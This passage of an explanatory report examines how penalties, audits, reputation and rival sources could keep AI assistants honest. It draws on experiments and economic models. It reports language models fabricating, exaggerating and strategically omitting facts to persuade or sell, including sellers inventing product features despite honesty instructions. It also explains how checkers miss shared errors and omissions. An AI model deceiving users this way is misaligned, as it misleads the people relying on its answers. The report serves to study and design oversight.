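2. The receiver can make between 2 and 8 checks, depending on the version of the game. Each check has a cost, and some tools give unreliable results.
3. The receiver estimates every score, including those the sender left out. It earns more for accurate estimates and less for spending on checks.
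4. The sender gains from an accurate estimate of some facts and from a high estimate of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of its claims, it loses its whole reward for persuasion in that episode.

Both models knew these rules and each other's aims. Senders had instructions to maximise their payoff, so the experiment shows what models can do when asked to persuade, not how often they lie by default. Five models played both roles, and each of the 25 pairings played 90 episodes, spread evenly over 15 variants of the game.

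The table shows results for the game with 12 facts. Fabrication measures how far claims about checkable facts departed from the truth, and exaggeration measures the same for uncheckable facts. Omission is the share of facts left out. All three measures give more weight to facts that matter more to the sender.

| Model | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Omission | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver |
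|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Fabrication brought little benefit. GPT-5 mini earned as much as Grok while fabricating a fifth as much, and GPT-4.1 mini, which made no false claims, earned only 0.06 less than the best sender. With 24 facts, receivers caught Kimi's fabrications more often, and Grok overtook Kimi. Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi, but receivers caught it far less often, which Mahmud and colleagues attribute to a better choice of what to leave out.

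They also conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. Across the two sizes of game, the correlation between the models' sender and receiver ratings is −0.92 without GPT-4.1 mini and 0.06 with it. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

GPT-4.1 mini failed as a receiver because it spent two to four times as much on checks as the other models, although its estimates were about as accurate. A further test indicated that choosing checks well was worth more than making many of them. The researchers told Grok which kinds of claims the most successful receivers had checked and limited its spending. In the game with 24 facts, its checking costs fell by 19 percent and its payoff rose by 6 percent, with no loss of accuracy.

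To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver play under two other sets of rules. In the free-talk version, claims carried no penalty and the receiver could check nothing. Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more, and GPT-5 mini's estimates were least accurate. In the other version, the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact that the sender chose to state. Fabrication largely disappeared, but Grok stated only the favourable facts. GPT-5 mini's estimates were nevertheless most accurate under these rules.

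This comparison covers one pair of models. The free-talk version also removed the cost of making claims, which may explain part of the increase in false claims, rather than the lack of checks. Theory predicts the move to omission when an audience isn't suspicious enough of silence. In the main experiment, receivers' estimates of unstated facts were only slightly below what they would have assumed without any message, and with 24 facts the difference was close to zero for most models. Senders therefore lose almost nothing by hiding a bad score from receivers like these.

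All five models date from 2025. Newer ones may fabricate less, or their fabrications may be harder to detect. Regulators should combine reliable checks of stated facts with a list of facts the assistant must state.

### Checks on deployed assistants

The most direct check is to open an assistant's *cited sources* and see whether they support its claims. This catches invented references, misquoted figures and outdated pages. It doesn't catch a false claim that the source also makes, perhaps because a seller planted it there, or a one-sided choice of true claims. The models in the flight-booking experiment would have passed this check, because they favoured the sponsor without stating anything false.

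Sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU's study of news answers, so a check of this kind would have many faults to find. But a fair penalty also depends on how often the checker misses faults or flags ones that don't exist. A regulator can measure both error rates by altering some of the citations in a set of answers and giving the set to the checker.

In *outside audits with known answers*, an auditor asks the assistant questions whose answers the auditor has already established. These audits can catch false claims that have no citation, and they don't require the company's cooperation. Sample size limits what they can find. If 1 percent of an assistant's answers are false, an audit of 100 independent questions has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false answer, and an audit of 300 has a 95 percent chance.

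Repeating a question adds less evidence than asking a new one. Full Fact's ten-week test produced about 7,700 answers to the same 22 questions, which made it well suited to showing how answers change from day to day. But if a regulator fined companies based on such a test, the companies could correct those 22 answers and leave everything else alone. An audit with penalties therefore needs new questions each time.

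Auditors also disagree about what counts as an error, so a company could reasonably contest a fine based on an overall error rate like those from the 2026 election tests. A fine for a specific false answer, with the evidence attached, is easier to defend. Many recommendations have no established right answer, so the auditor has to compare what the system recommends with and without a sponsor.

*A second model* can check far more answers than people can. It works best when given the evidence and a narrow question. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI fact-checker's ratings correlated well with those of professionals. That supports using such a checker to compare thousands of answers, but a company can't work out from a correlation how often it will be wrongly fined.

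Checkers that are too suspicious also do damage. In MixTalk, GPT-5 mini rejected true claims about facts that made up 22 percent of the total weight, compared with 5 to 7 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 mini was still one of the two best receivers, because the game didn't penalise it for harming honest senders by disbelieving them.

Errors that two models share are harder to catch by having one model check the other. Suppose 40 of 100 false answers repeat a web page that the checker also relies on. If the checker catches 80 percent of the other 60, it finds only 48 of the 100. Asking the same model twice, as Kalai and colleagues did, also misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently. A human rival or a model from another company may make different errors, but they may also have their own interests.

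### Reasons that a checker can partly verify

An intermediary can also attach reasons in a form that is easy to check. Bańka and Chudziak tested this with two copies of GPT-4.1. One acted as a trader and proposed a financial trade, and the other acted as a risk manager and approved or rejected it. In one condition, the trader also wrote a short explanation and filled in up to four fixed fields: whether the trade was meant to reduce risk or to speculate, whether its risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes was within the limit, and how confident the trader was.

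The manager audited a random sample of the proposals and compared some or all of the fields with the true values. Each configuration ran for 1,000 episodes. About half of these episodes involved trades that were just within the limits, so the manager couldn't judge the trades from the proposal alone.

With the fields, the manager approved more than 96 percent of these borderline trades. Without them, it approved about 9 percent when it never audited and none when it always did. In every reported condition with fields, at most 1.2 percent of all approved trades broke the limits. But under the rules, the manager was supposed to reject borderline trades without fields, which explains most of the difference in approvals. With fields, the approval rate was also nearly as high when the manager never audited, so it doesn't show that the audits worked.

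Bańka and Chudziak argue that the threat of an audit kept the trader honest. This can be tested with their deterrence condition. The manager audited 30 percent of proposals, so the detection probability was at most 30 percent.

| Trader's gain | Penalty if caught | Detection probability needed | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
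| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, a false report would have been profitable, ignoring small differences in the cost of writing it, but hardly any bad trades got through. The trader seems to have been honest for reasons other than the penalty. This fits the flight-booking experiments, in which the size of the commission had little effect on what models did. A company that trains a model to maximise profit could get a trader that does respond to such incentives.

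The paper also reports that checking one random field kept bad approvals as low as checking all four. But no audits failed when the manager checked one field, while 22 percent failed with two fields and 26 percent with four. This is puzzling, because if a quarter of full audits find a fault in at least one of the four fields, checking one at random should find a fault at least 6 percent of the time. Perhaps most of the faults appeared only when the manager compared two fields with each other. If so, checking one field at a time would miss them in a real system as well.

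For a shopping assistant, the fields could be the price, the source of the durability score, the names of the alternatives it considered and whether anyone pays a commission. A program could easily compare the first two with a database, and anyone could see if the commission field was blank. Verifying the commission is harder because it requires access to the company's contracts. Bańka and Chudziak assumed that every audit reveals the truth, but for fields like this one, an auditor would first have to obtain the records.

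## Using reputation as the penalty

Fines and audits require someone with the authority and money to carry them out. Customers who catch a company making a false report can penalise it by taking their business elsewhere, and unlike a plaintiff, they don't have to prove damage. Whether this keeps the company honest depends on how much future business it expects, how often customers discover false reports, and how many of them then leave.

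### When the fear of losing customers is enough

Suppose a company earns a profit of π in each period from a customer who trusts its assistant, and a lie brings it an extra gain g. Money that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much to it now. This *discount factor* also allows for the chance that the business won't last. The future trade with this customer is then worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

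If the customer catches the lie with probability d and then leaves for good, telling the truth is the better choice when

g ≤ d × δπ/(1 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a profit of 1 a period, future trade is worth 9. If the probability of detection is 5 percent, the threat of losing that trade deters lies that would gain the company up to 0.45. The same limit applies if the company lies in every period. With a gain of 0.45, it would earn 1.45 a period instead of 1 but lose the customer sooner, so lying and honesty would each be worth 10 in total.

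The limit is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| The customer finds out only ten periods later | 0.16 |
| The customer comes back after three periods | 0.12 |
| The customer moves only a fifth of their business elsewhere | 0.09 |
| The company expects to close soon (discount factor of 0.5) | 0.05 |
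| Honest mistakes also drive the customer away, with a chance of 1% a period | 0.33 |
| 100 customers hear the same lie, and all leave if one of them catches it | 8.9 |

The shopper's future business has to be worth $800 to the dishwasher company, the same as the fine in the earlier example with 5 percent detection. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, that requires a profit of about $8 a month. A company might earn that much from a subscriber, but is unlikely to earn it from an occasional user of the free version. Shoppers may also need years to learn that a dishwasher doesn't last, which weakens the deterrent further.

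Companies that are about to leave a market have little reason to protect their reputations. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback on sellers rose by 44 percent before they left the site. A large AI company is unlikely to leave the market, but it could retire an assistant with a bad record and release the next one under a new name.

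The last row of the table shows how much publicity matters. With each lie, the company risks losing only one customer if customers keep what they find to themselves, but it can lose everyone who was told the same thing if a newspaper or consumer group reports it. Such reports are harder to write about an assistant, because its answers are private and vary from one user to the next.

### What users do after they see an error

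The condition assumes that customers leave when they catch a false report. The best evidence on this is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool got it right. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

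| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is a benchmark, half a dollar times the success rate. It fell by 44 percent from the first row to the last, while bids fell by only 22 percent. Participants who had seen few failures were cautious, perhaps because they had to write the prompts themselves. But those who had watched the tool fail half the time still bid nearly as much as it was worth. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

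In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 49 percent of participants said that encountering false statements by chatbots had left their trust unchanged, 20 percent reported a minor decrease and 31 percent a significant loss. Some of the last group hadn't known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example. Only two participants said they had cut back to using chatbots as a supporting tool.

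*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted users' reactions to different kinds of error. After an invented statement, 18 percent expressed distrust and 15 percent expected to change how they used AI, while 20 percent accepted that AI can make mistakes. After a biased answer, the most common reaction, at 40 percent, was to consider the error minor. That is discouraging for the use of reputation as a penalty, because a biased answer is more likely than an invented one to serve the company's interests.

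None of these studies followed paying customers to see whether they cancelled. The use of chatbots for news grew over the past year, when their errors were widely reported. That doesn't suggest that many people leave, although the growth could hide some switching between companies. If a company loses about a fifth of a customer's business when a falsehood is exposed, as the fall in bids might suggest, the example's limit is 0.09 rather than 0.45. All the participants in the studies knew about the errors, whereas most users who receive a false answer never find out.

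### Telling people what they already believe

Reputation can also make reports less accurate. An audience that can't check a report may judge its source by whether the report sounds right. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model (*Media Bias and Reputation*, 2005), news outlets therefore slant their reports towards what readers expect, which can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the outlets.

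To see why, suppose an assistant compares two products, A and B. If it is well informed, its evidence points to the better product 90 percent of the time, and if it is poorly informed, 70 percent of the time. The audience considers the two kinds of assistant equally likely. The assistant doesn't know which kind it is and earns no commission. Its only goal is to seem well informed. Before hearing from it, the audience is 60 percent sure that A is better.

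An honest assistant would recommend A in 58 percent of cases if it were well informed and in 54 percent if it were not. So hearing "A" raises the audience's belief that the assistant is well informed from 50 to 52 percent, and hearing "B" lowers it to 48. If nobody ever learns which product was better, the assistant does best to say "A" whatever its evidence shows.

Later feedback on the facts changes this. A recommendation that turns out right raises the assistant's standing to 56 percent, and one that turns out wrong lowers it to 25. When the assistant's evidence favours B, there is a 73 percent chance that B really is better, so an assistant that expects the facts to come out should say "B". Honest reporting then depends on how often they do come out:

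| Audience's initial confidence in A | Chance that B is better when the evidence favours B | How often the facts must come out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0% |
| 60% | 73% | 22% |
| 70% | 63% | 51% |
| 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 31% | No frequency is enough |

Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when readers get independent evidence on what happened. But the last row shows that feedback can't correct a strong belief. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses experts, such as stock analysts, whose audience always learns the facts. When there are only two possible findings, the expert reports honestly if the audience's initial belief lies between 1 − a and a, where a is the expert's average accuracy. In this example, that range is 20 to 80 percent. With a continuous range of findings, complete honesty is impossible except in special cases. In the paper's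 main examples, experts lean towards what the audience expects, because an extreme claim makes them look poorly informed.

This matters most for warnings about unlikely dangers. In the earlier cleaning product example, a warning was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 10 percent. Suppose users initially put the chance at 5 percent, and an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time finds evidence of danger. The chance rises to 17 percent, so the user should hear about it. But a flat statement that the product is dangerous would be wrong 83 percent of the time, so an assistant that maximizes its chance of being proved right will say the product is safe.

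The system would do better to state the 17 percent if its audience kept a public record scored with the squared rule described earlier. Without such a record, stating the strength of the evidence doesn't help much. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) finds that experts who want to appear well informed can credibly tell their audience which way the evidence points but not how strongly. The 2006 paper finds that experts are instead tempted to exaggerate when they know how good they are and the audience expects their best overall estimate.

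These results concern a single expert whose reward is the audience's opinion of it. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) show in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that an informed reporter can have reason to tell the truth when it competes with an uninformed one to be chosen.

### Avoiding truths that look biased

Some companies worry more about seeming biased than about seeming ignorant. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an honest adviser who wants the same decision as the audience but knows that the audience suspects a bias. He had human advisers in mind, such as a social scientist advising a policy maker or a broker advising an investor.

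Suppose shoppers think there is an even chance that an assistant's company secretly takes a commission from A's maker. A company that does would always recommend A. An honest assistant recommends the machine that its evidence favours, which is the better one 75 percent of the time. After each purchase, shoppers learn which machine was better and revise their opinion of the company:

| Recommendation | Better machine | Chance that the company is honest |
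|---|---|---|
| A | A | 43% |
| A | B | 20% |
| B | A or B | 100% |

If an honest company recommends A and turns out to be right, its reputation for honesty still falls from 50 to 43 percent, because a company on commission would recommend A more often. Recommending B would show that it was not on commission, even if B proved to be the worse machine. In this model, the honest company always loses some reputation by recommending A, and feedback on which machine is better changes only how much.

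If future business matters enough, the honest company starts recommending B even when its evidence favours A. Recommending A then damages a company's reputation even more, so a company on commission also stops recommending it. Morris shows that past a certain point neither kind of company conveys any information. This happens even if the honest company protects its reputation only so that people will listen to its good advice in future.

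Concern for reputation also leads a biased adviser to give less biased advice, and it may help the audience learn which kind of adviser it has. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss. The honest adviser will tell the truth if the present decision matters enough compared with later ones. The problem is therefore worst when a company that expects a lot of future business answers minor questions, and an AI assistant answers a great many of those.

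In the model, reputation can also enforce honesty if the adviser can prove afterwards what information it had. Human experts often can't do this because much of their judgement is tacit, but an AI company can log the sources its assistant retrieved, and a consumer group could then check that the evidence favoured A. Honesty is also possible if the adviser is never mistaken, since any wrong recommendation would then show that it had lied, but all current assistants make mistakes.

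A company that fears looking partisan has a similar reason to have its assistant soften accurate criticism of a party or decline to compare candidates. The results of this year's election tests are consistent with this motive but don't prove it, because companies may also have decided that chatbots shouldn't give voting advice. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that concern for reputation can sometimes lead unbiased experts to deliberately take the provocative position rather than the safe one.

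### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies are probably the closest human precedent. Investors who can't examine a bond themselves rely on its rating, but the agency earns most of its income from issuers, who want a high rating. Defenders of this arrangement argued that no agency would risk its reputation for the fee on a single bond.

How rating agencies are paid affects their ratings. Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, while Moody's already charged issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared bonds that both agencies had rated and reported in 2012 that Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's before the change. Once it charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is close to an ideal test of motive because both agencies rated the same bonds and only Standard & Poor's changed who paid it.

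The most expensive failure involved mortgage securities. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The figure doesn't separate inflated ratings from honest mistakes about house prices. But the repeated-dealing condition suggests that reputation would have been a weak restraint, because the fees were large and immediate and investors would discover inflated ratings only in a downturn. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet argued in a 2009 model that reputation disciplines an agency only if enough of its income comes from other business. The same reasoning applies to an AI company whose income shifts from subscriptions to advertising.

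Investors didn't abandon the agencies afterwards, and the same three still issue the great majority of ratings. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to greater legal liability. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in 2015 that the agencies' corporate bond ratings then became lower but no more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The effect was strongest where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch and so had more reputation to protect. Morris's model predicts this behaviour from a reporter whose audience suspects it of being too generous. A regulator who penalises AI assistants only for excessive praise should expect some unjustified criticism from them.

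### AI sellers in simulated markets

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether reputation restrains language models. Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o play both sellers and buyers. Sellers privately chose the quality of their goods and the quality they advertised, and buyers rated them afterwards. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers exploited them. Sellers deceived buyers less when they could stake money on a claim, and a buyer could win that money by showing that the claim was false. An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers found the same.

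A stake works even for a seller who is about to leave the market, because the seller has already put the money down. But its size has to meet the same condition as a fine. The buyers in this simulation always learned the true quality after the purchase, and if few shoppers would find out, the stake would have to be much larger.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) studies a platform that can't check sellers' claims and sees only customers' complaints. The sellers were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, working with product data from 3,350 real brands. Each seller saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. It could add claims, such as that the product was waterproof. The fabrication rate is the share of added claims that the product's full record doesn't support.

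Telling the models to be honest didn't stop them from fabricating. The researchers tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict rule and an appeal to ethics. When the models were also instructed to beat their competitors, fabrication rates ranged from 43 to 93 percent, compared with 82 to 99 percent without an honesty instruction. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1 mini (48 percent) and Gemini (43 percent). This was a harsh test because the instructions to compete gave the models attractiveness as their only objective.

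Four language models acting as shoppers chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80 percent of the time.

### A penalty based on complaints

Each seller in this market has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which the platform displays as a star rating. A lower rating brings fewer sales, and the rating recovers slowly by itself. In each round the platform observes D, the seller's complaint rate, and reduces the reputation by

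penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The parameter c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints. Satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so even an honest seller receives some complaints. The platform estimates that background rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints and adds a margin. If the background rate is 5 percent and the margin is half that rate, the allowance is 7.5 percent. A seller with complaints from 7 percent of customers is not penalized, and one with complaints from 10 percent is penalized for the excess 2.5 percentage points.

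The factor 1 + λr increases the penalty per excess complaint for highly rated sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The platform can't estimate λ from complaints alone, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled.

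The allowance protected honest sellers, as a comparison of penalty rules shows:

| Rule | Honest seller's sales retained |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Complaint-based penalty with the allowance | 100% |
| The same penalty without the allowance | 89% |
| Constant penalty per complaint | 91% |
| Recent complaints weighted more heavily | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Penalty when accumulated complaints pass a threshold | 96% |

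The penalty with the allowance also gave the best combination of few misled buyers and little harm to honest sellers for all four models. The allowance would protect small sellers less well, because their complaint rates vary more by chance. An honest seller with 100 sales in a round and a 5 percent background complaint rate has about a 13 percent chance of exceeding the allowance. With 1,000 sales, the chance is negligible. An AI company has more than enough users overall, but it could face the same problem on rarely discussed topics.

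### Why the penalty alone barely worked

A lower rating can protect buyers by diverting them to other sellers, even if the seller goes on lying. Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the loss of sales would make the models themselves more truthful. They compared four versions of the market:

| Penalty | Message to the seller after a loss of reputation | Change in fabrication |
|---|---|---|
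| No | None | Baseline |
| No | General advice to review its work, at the same times as in the last row | Almost none |
| Yes | The same general advice | Almost none |
| Yes | Its score and sales fell after its last change, so it should reverse that change | Down by 17 to 62 points |

The penalty alone, in the third row, barely changed the models' behaviour. They had the goal of maximising long-run sales, and information showing that sales depended on their rating and that the rating was falling. They either didn't connect the fall to their false claims or didn't act on the connection. Fabrication fell only when a message after each loss instructed them to undo what they had just changed. The reductions in the table are for a version that repeated the reminder in later rounds. When the message appeared only in the round after a loss, the models resumed inventing claims once their rating had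 recovered.

Explaining the rule in advance was less effective than the message. When the instructions said in every round that false claims lead to complaints and fewer sales, the models often gave this as a reason for changing their listings, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50 percent, compared with 6 to 31 percent with the message.

Yang and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest. The message never mentions honesty, but it does include instructions for the model. The researchers also report that showing a version of it in every round made the models honest even where lying carried no penalty, which suggests that much of the effect came from the text. The safer conclusion is that a penalty changes a model's behavior if somebody traces the loss to its cause and passes that on to the model. For a deployed assistant,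 that somebody is the company, so a rating that nobody there acts on will probably have little effect on the answers.

These models are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones may be better at working out why they are losing sales and at finding lies that draw no complaints. A formula generated the buyers' complaints, and the sellers were instructed to sell. A neutral adviser without that instruction would presumably fabricate less to begin with, so a penalty could reduce fabrication by less.

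### Lying within the allowance

An allowance for mistaken complaints also leaves room for some real lies. Let q be the background rate of mistaken complaints, d the chance that a misled customer complains, and m the margin. A seller whose fabrication misleads a share f of its customers receives complaints at the rate df + q(1 − f). The seller can raise f until this reaches the allowance of (1 + m)q, which gives

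f = mq/(d − q).

With mistaken complaints at 5 percent, detection at 50 percent and a margin of half, f is 0.025/0.45, so about 5.6 percent fabrication goes unpunished. The result depends heavily on how many misled customers complain:

| Mistaken complaints | Misled customers who complain | Fabrication that goes unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
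| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 7.5% or fewer | All of it |

When the models in the experiment were told about the allowance and asked to stay just below it, they overshot to fabrication rates of 47 to 77 percent and lost their reputations. A company with a data team could exploit the allowance more precisely.

The bottom rows of the table are the realistic ones for AI assistants. A buyer notices when a waterproof jacket lets in rain, but someone given a false account of a candidate's record may never find out it was false. If 5 percent of misled users complain and 5 percent of accurately informed users complain by mistake, the complaint rate is the same whether or not the assistant lies.

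A rating based on complaints can even favour false answers over true ones. Suppose users complain about 8 percent of true answers that contradict what they believe and 2 percent of false answers that confirm it. A platform that allows a complaint rate of up to 7.5 percent would penalise the true answers but not the false ones, and a company that trained its assistant to avoid complaints would teach it to agree with its users. A platform that uses complaints should therefore check a random sample of them against evidence, along with some answers that drew no complaint, and base the rating on the errors it confirms.

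## Adding a second source

Complaints expose a false report slowly, because somebody has to notice it, object and persuade others to leave. A second source can contradict the report before the shopper buys anything. The risk of being contradicted may make the first source more honest, but the two sources may also compete by exaggerating. A second source that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little.

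### Two assistants with opposite interests

*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) analyses two senders who both know the state but want opposite decisions. As in the one-sender game, larger misstatements carry larger penalties for the sender. The paper's examples are newspapers, candidates and litigants, so applying the model to AI assistants is again an extension.

Suppose the dishwasher example has a second assistant. The first still favors A whenever A's advantage is above −1, and the second favors B unless A's advantage is above 1. Each gains 1 if the shopper buys the dishwasher it favors, and each loses the square of its own misstatement (k = 1). They report at the same time, and the shopper believes whichever report is further from zero. A shopper who averages the two reports makes the same choices.

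If A's advantage were 0.25 and the first assistant always reported it truthfully, the second could report −0.26, pay 0.26 and win. If the first always reported 0.75, the second could not profitably beat it and would tell the truth, but then the first would have no reason to exaggerate. Neither pattern is stable, so each assistant mixes true reports with exaggerations of varying size.

| A's true advantage | First assistant tells the truth | Second assistant tells the truth | Shopper wrongly buys B |
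|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 36% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 75% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 96% | 3% |
| 0.5 or more, up to 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The roles reverse when B is better. When the lead exceeds 0.5 in either direction, an assistant would lose more by contradicting the truth than it could gain, so both assistants are honest.

Overall, a shopper with two assistants buys the wrong machine in 3.3 percent of cases. With one assistant and the same k, the rate was 8.3 percent for shoppers who discounted its reports correctly and 16.7 percent for those who believed them. To match the two-assistant rate with a single assistant, a regulator would have to raise k to 6.25 for shoppers who discount correctly and to 25 for those who believe the reports. The two assistants together also incur no more in penalties than the one did alone, about 0.056 per question.

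When the assistants differ, the audience should not treat their claims equally. Vaccari describes this as dividing the burden of proof according to each source's bias and lying costs. Sanesi and Vaccari find that when the second source's lying cost rises, that source never needs a larger counterclaim to overturn a given report from the first, and sometimes a smaller one is enough.

### A problem with believing the more extreme report

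Vaccari presents these strategies as an equilibrium with a fully rational audience, but the worked example contradicts this. The two assistants recommend different machines in 5.6 percent of cases, and in 60 percent of those the assistant with the more extreme report recommends the worse machine.

An assistant whose machine is worse usually gives up and tells the truth. When it lies, it needs a large lie to win, while its opponent can often rely on the truth or a smaller exaggeration. A shopper who worked this out would side with the milder report, and the assistants would then change what they say. The same problem arises in Sanesi and Vaccari's symmetric example, which has a normally distributed state and gains that vary with it.

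The results are therefore more reliable as predictions about shoppers who average two answers, or who use a comparison site that averages them, than about shoppers who reason perfectly. Averaging may well be closer to what people do.

Equilibria in which the audience always chooses correctly also exist. Vaccari rejects them because they require the audience to hold a strange belief after an unexpected report, namely that one sender deliberately acted against its own interest.

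### When two sources are better than one

Sanesi and Vaccari's main result is that adding an oppositely biased source helps the audience if that source faces high enough lying costs. As its costs rise, the second source misreports in fewer states, and it still limits how much the first source can mislead the audience. This conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed equilibrium, because the audience could ignore the first source and follow the second.

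So competition may explain only part of the improvement. In the earlier one-assistant example, raising k to 16 cut wrong choices to 2.1 percent. If a regulator can find a source that loses a lot by lying, such as a testing organisation with strict liability, replacing the biased assistant with that source may work nearly as well as adding a rival.

A very sceptical audience may do better with one source. In the earlier example with k = 1, a shopper who bought A only on a report of at least 1 never chose wrongly. A shopper who requires a report of at least 0.8 does equally well with one source or with the two assistants. One source is better for shoppers who require more than that, up to 1.2, where too much scepticism starts to do more harm than good.

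Whether competition helps therefore depends on which one-source equilibrium it is compared with. Requirements of 0.5 and 1 are both possible, and they lead to opposite conclusions. To avoid choosing equilibria that favor one conclusion, Sanesi and Vaccari apply the stricter selection test introduced earlier to both markets. It selects the requirement of 0.5 with one source and the equilibrium described above with two.

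Under this test, two sources are better than one when their biases, costs and prospects are mirror images of each other. The published proof assumes that the audience responds optimally to both reports, so the problem with the equilibrium also applies to the proof. Two sources are still better than one in the dishwasher example.

### Better decisions and total welfare

Total welfare can fall even when the audience makes better decisions. In a numerical example from Sanesi and Vaccari, the state has a standard normal distribution. Choosing A instead of B is worth the state to the audience, the state plus 0.8 to the first source, and the state minus 0.1 to the second. The first source has a k of 17.5.

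On its own, the first source reports 0.1 in every state from −0.1 to 0.1, and the audience chooses A. At −0.1, this misstatement of 0.2 costs 17.5 × 0.04 = 0.7, exactly what the source gains. The audience chooses wrongly between −0.1 and 0. Compared with a fully informed decision, the average effects are:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Audience | −0.0020 |
| First source, before lying costs | +0.0299 |
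| Second source | −0.0060 |
| First source's lying costs | −0.0186 |
| Total | +0.0033 |

The total is 1.5468 with full information and 1.5502 with the single source. If the second source also reports and its lying cost is high enough, the audience's decisions approach those it would make with full information, so the total falls back towards 1.5468. The two goals can therefore conflict, though the difference here is only 0.2 percent. They agree when the second source opposes A at least as strongly as the first favours it.

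This is a weak argument for leaving a shopping assistant unopposed. A commission mostly moves money from a manufacturer to an AI company, and Sanesi and Vaccari say their conclusion requires real social stakes rather than transfers. A fine is also a transfer, but their calculation counts lying costs as losses. The argument applies better to decisions that affect third parties, such as votes.

### Two sources in the laboratory

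People have behaved less well than the theory suggests. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) had groups of three play 30 rounds of a similar game. Two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was negative or positive. One sender always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Lying cost each sender an amount proportional to the misstatement.

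Decision-makers did no better with reports from two senders than with reports from one. Each sender spent about as much on misreporting as a lone sender did, so total spending roughly doubled. The senders persuaded decision-makers less often for the money they spent, and total welfare fell. Decision-makers sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little.

Earlier experiments without lying costs had mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues cite two in which a second expert didn't improve decisions about a one-dimensional question, and one in which it did for a question with several dimensions. A regulator should therefore test whether users can make sense of two conflicting answers before relying on competition to protect them.

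Another option is to bar one party from reporting. This may give the decision-maker a better outcome in the model in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, where the parties can withhold facts and incur a cost to report them.

### An expert and an impostor

The second source may have the same goal as the first but different knowledge. Hörner and Onuchic study a judge who hears from an expert and an impostor and has to pick the expert. Both speakers want only to be picked. The paper's main application is AI training, where a person compares two answers and rewards one. In this case, the expert is a system with access to the right source, and the impostor is one that invents a plausible answer.

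In the basic model, the true answer is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1. The expert knows it and the impostor knows nothing about it. The judge has a rough estimate, which is off by at most some known amount. If that amount is 0.5 and her estimate is 0.3, any report below −0.2 must be false.

1. If only one report is consistent with what the judge knows, it comes from the expert, and she learns the exact answer.
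2. If both are consistent, she has no reason to think either speaker more likely to be the expert.
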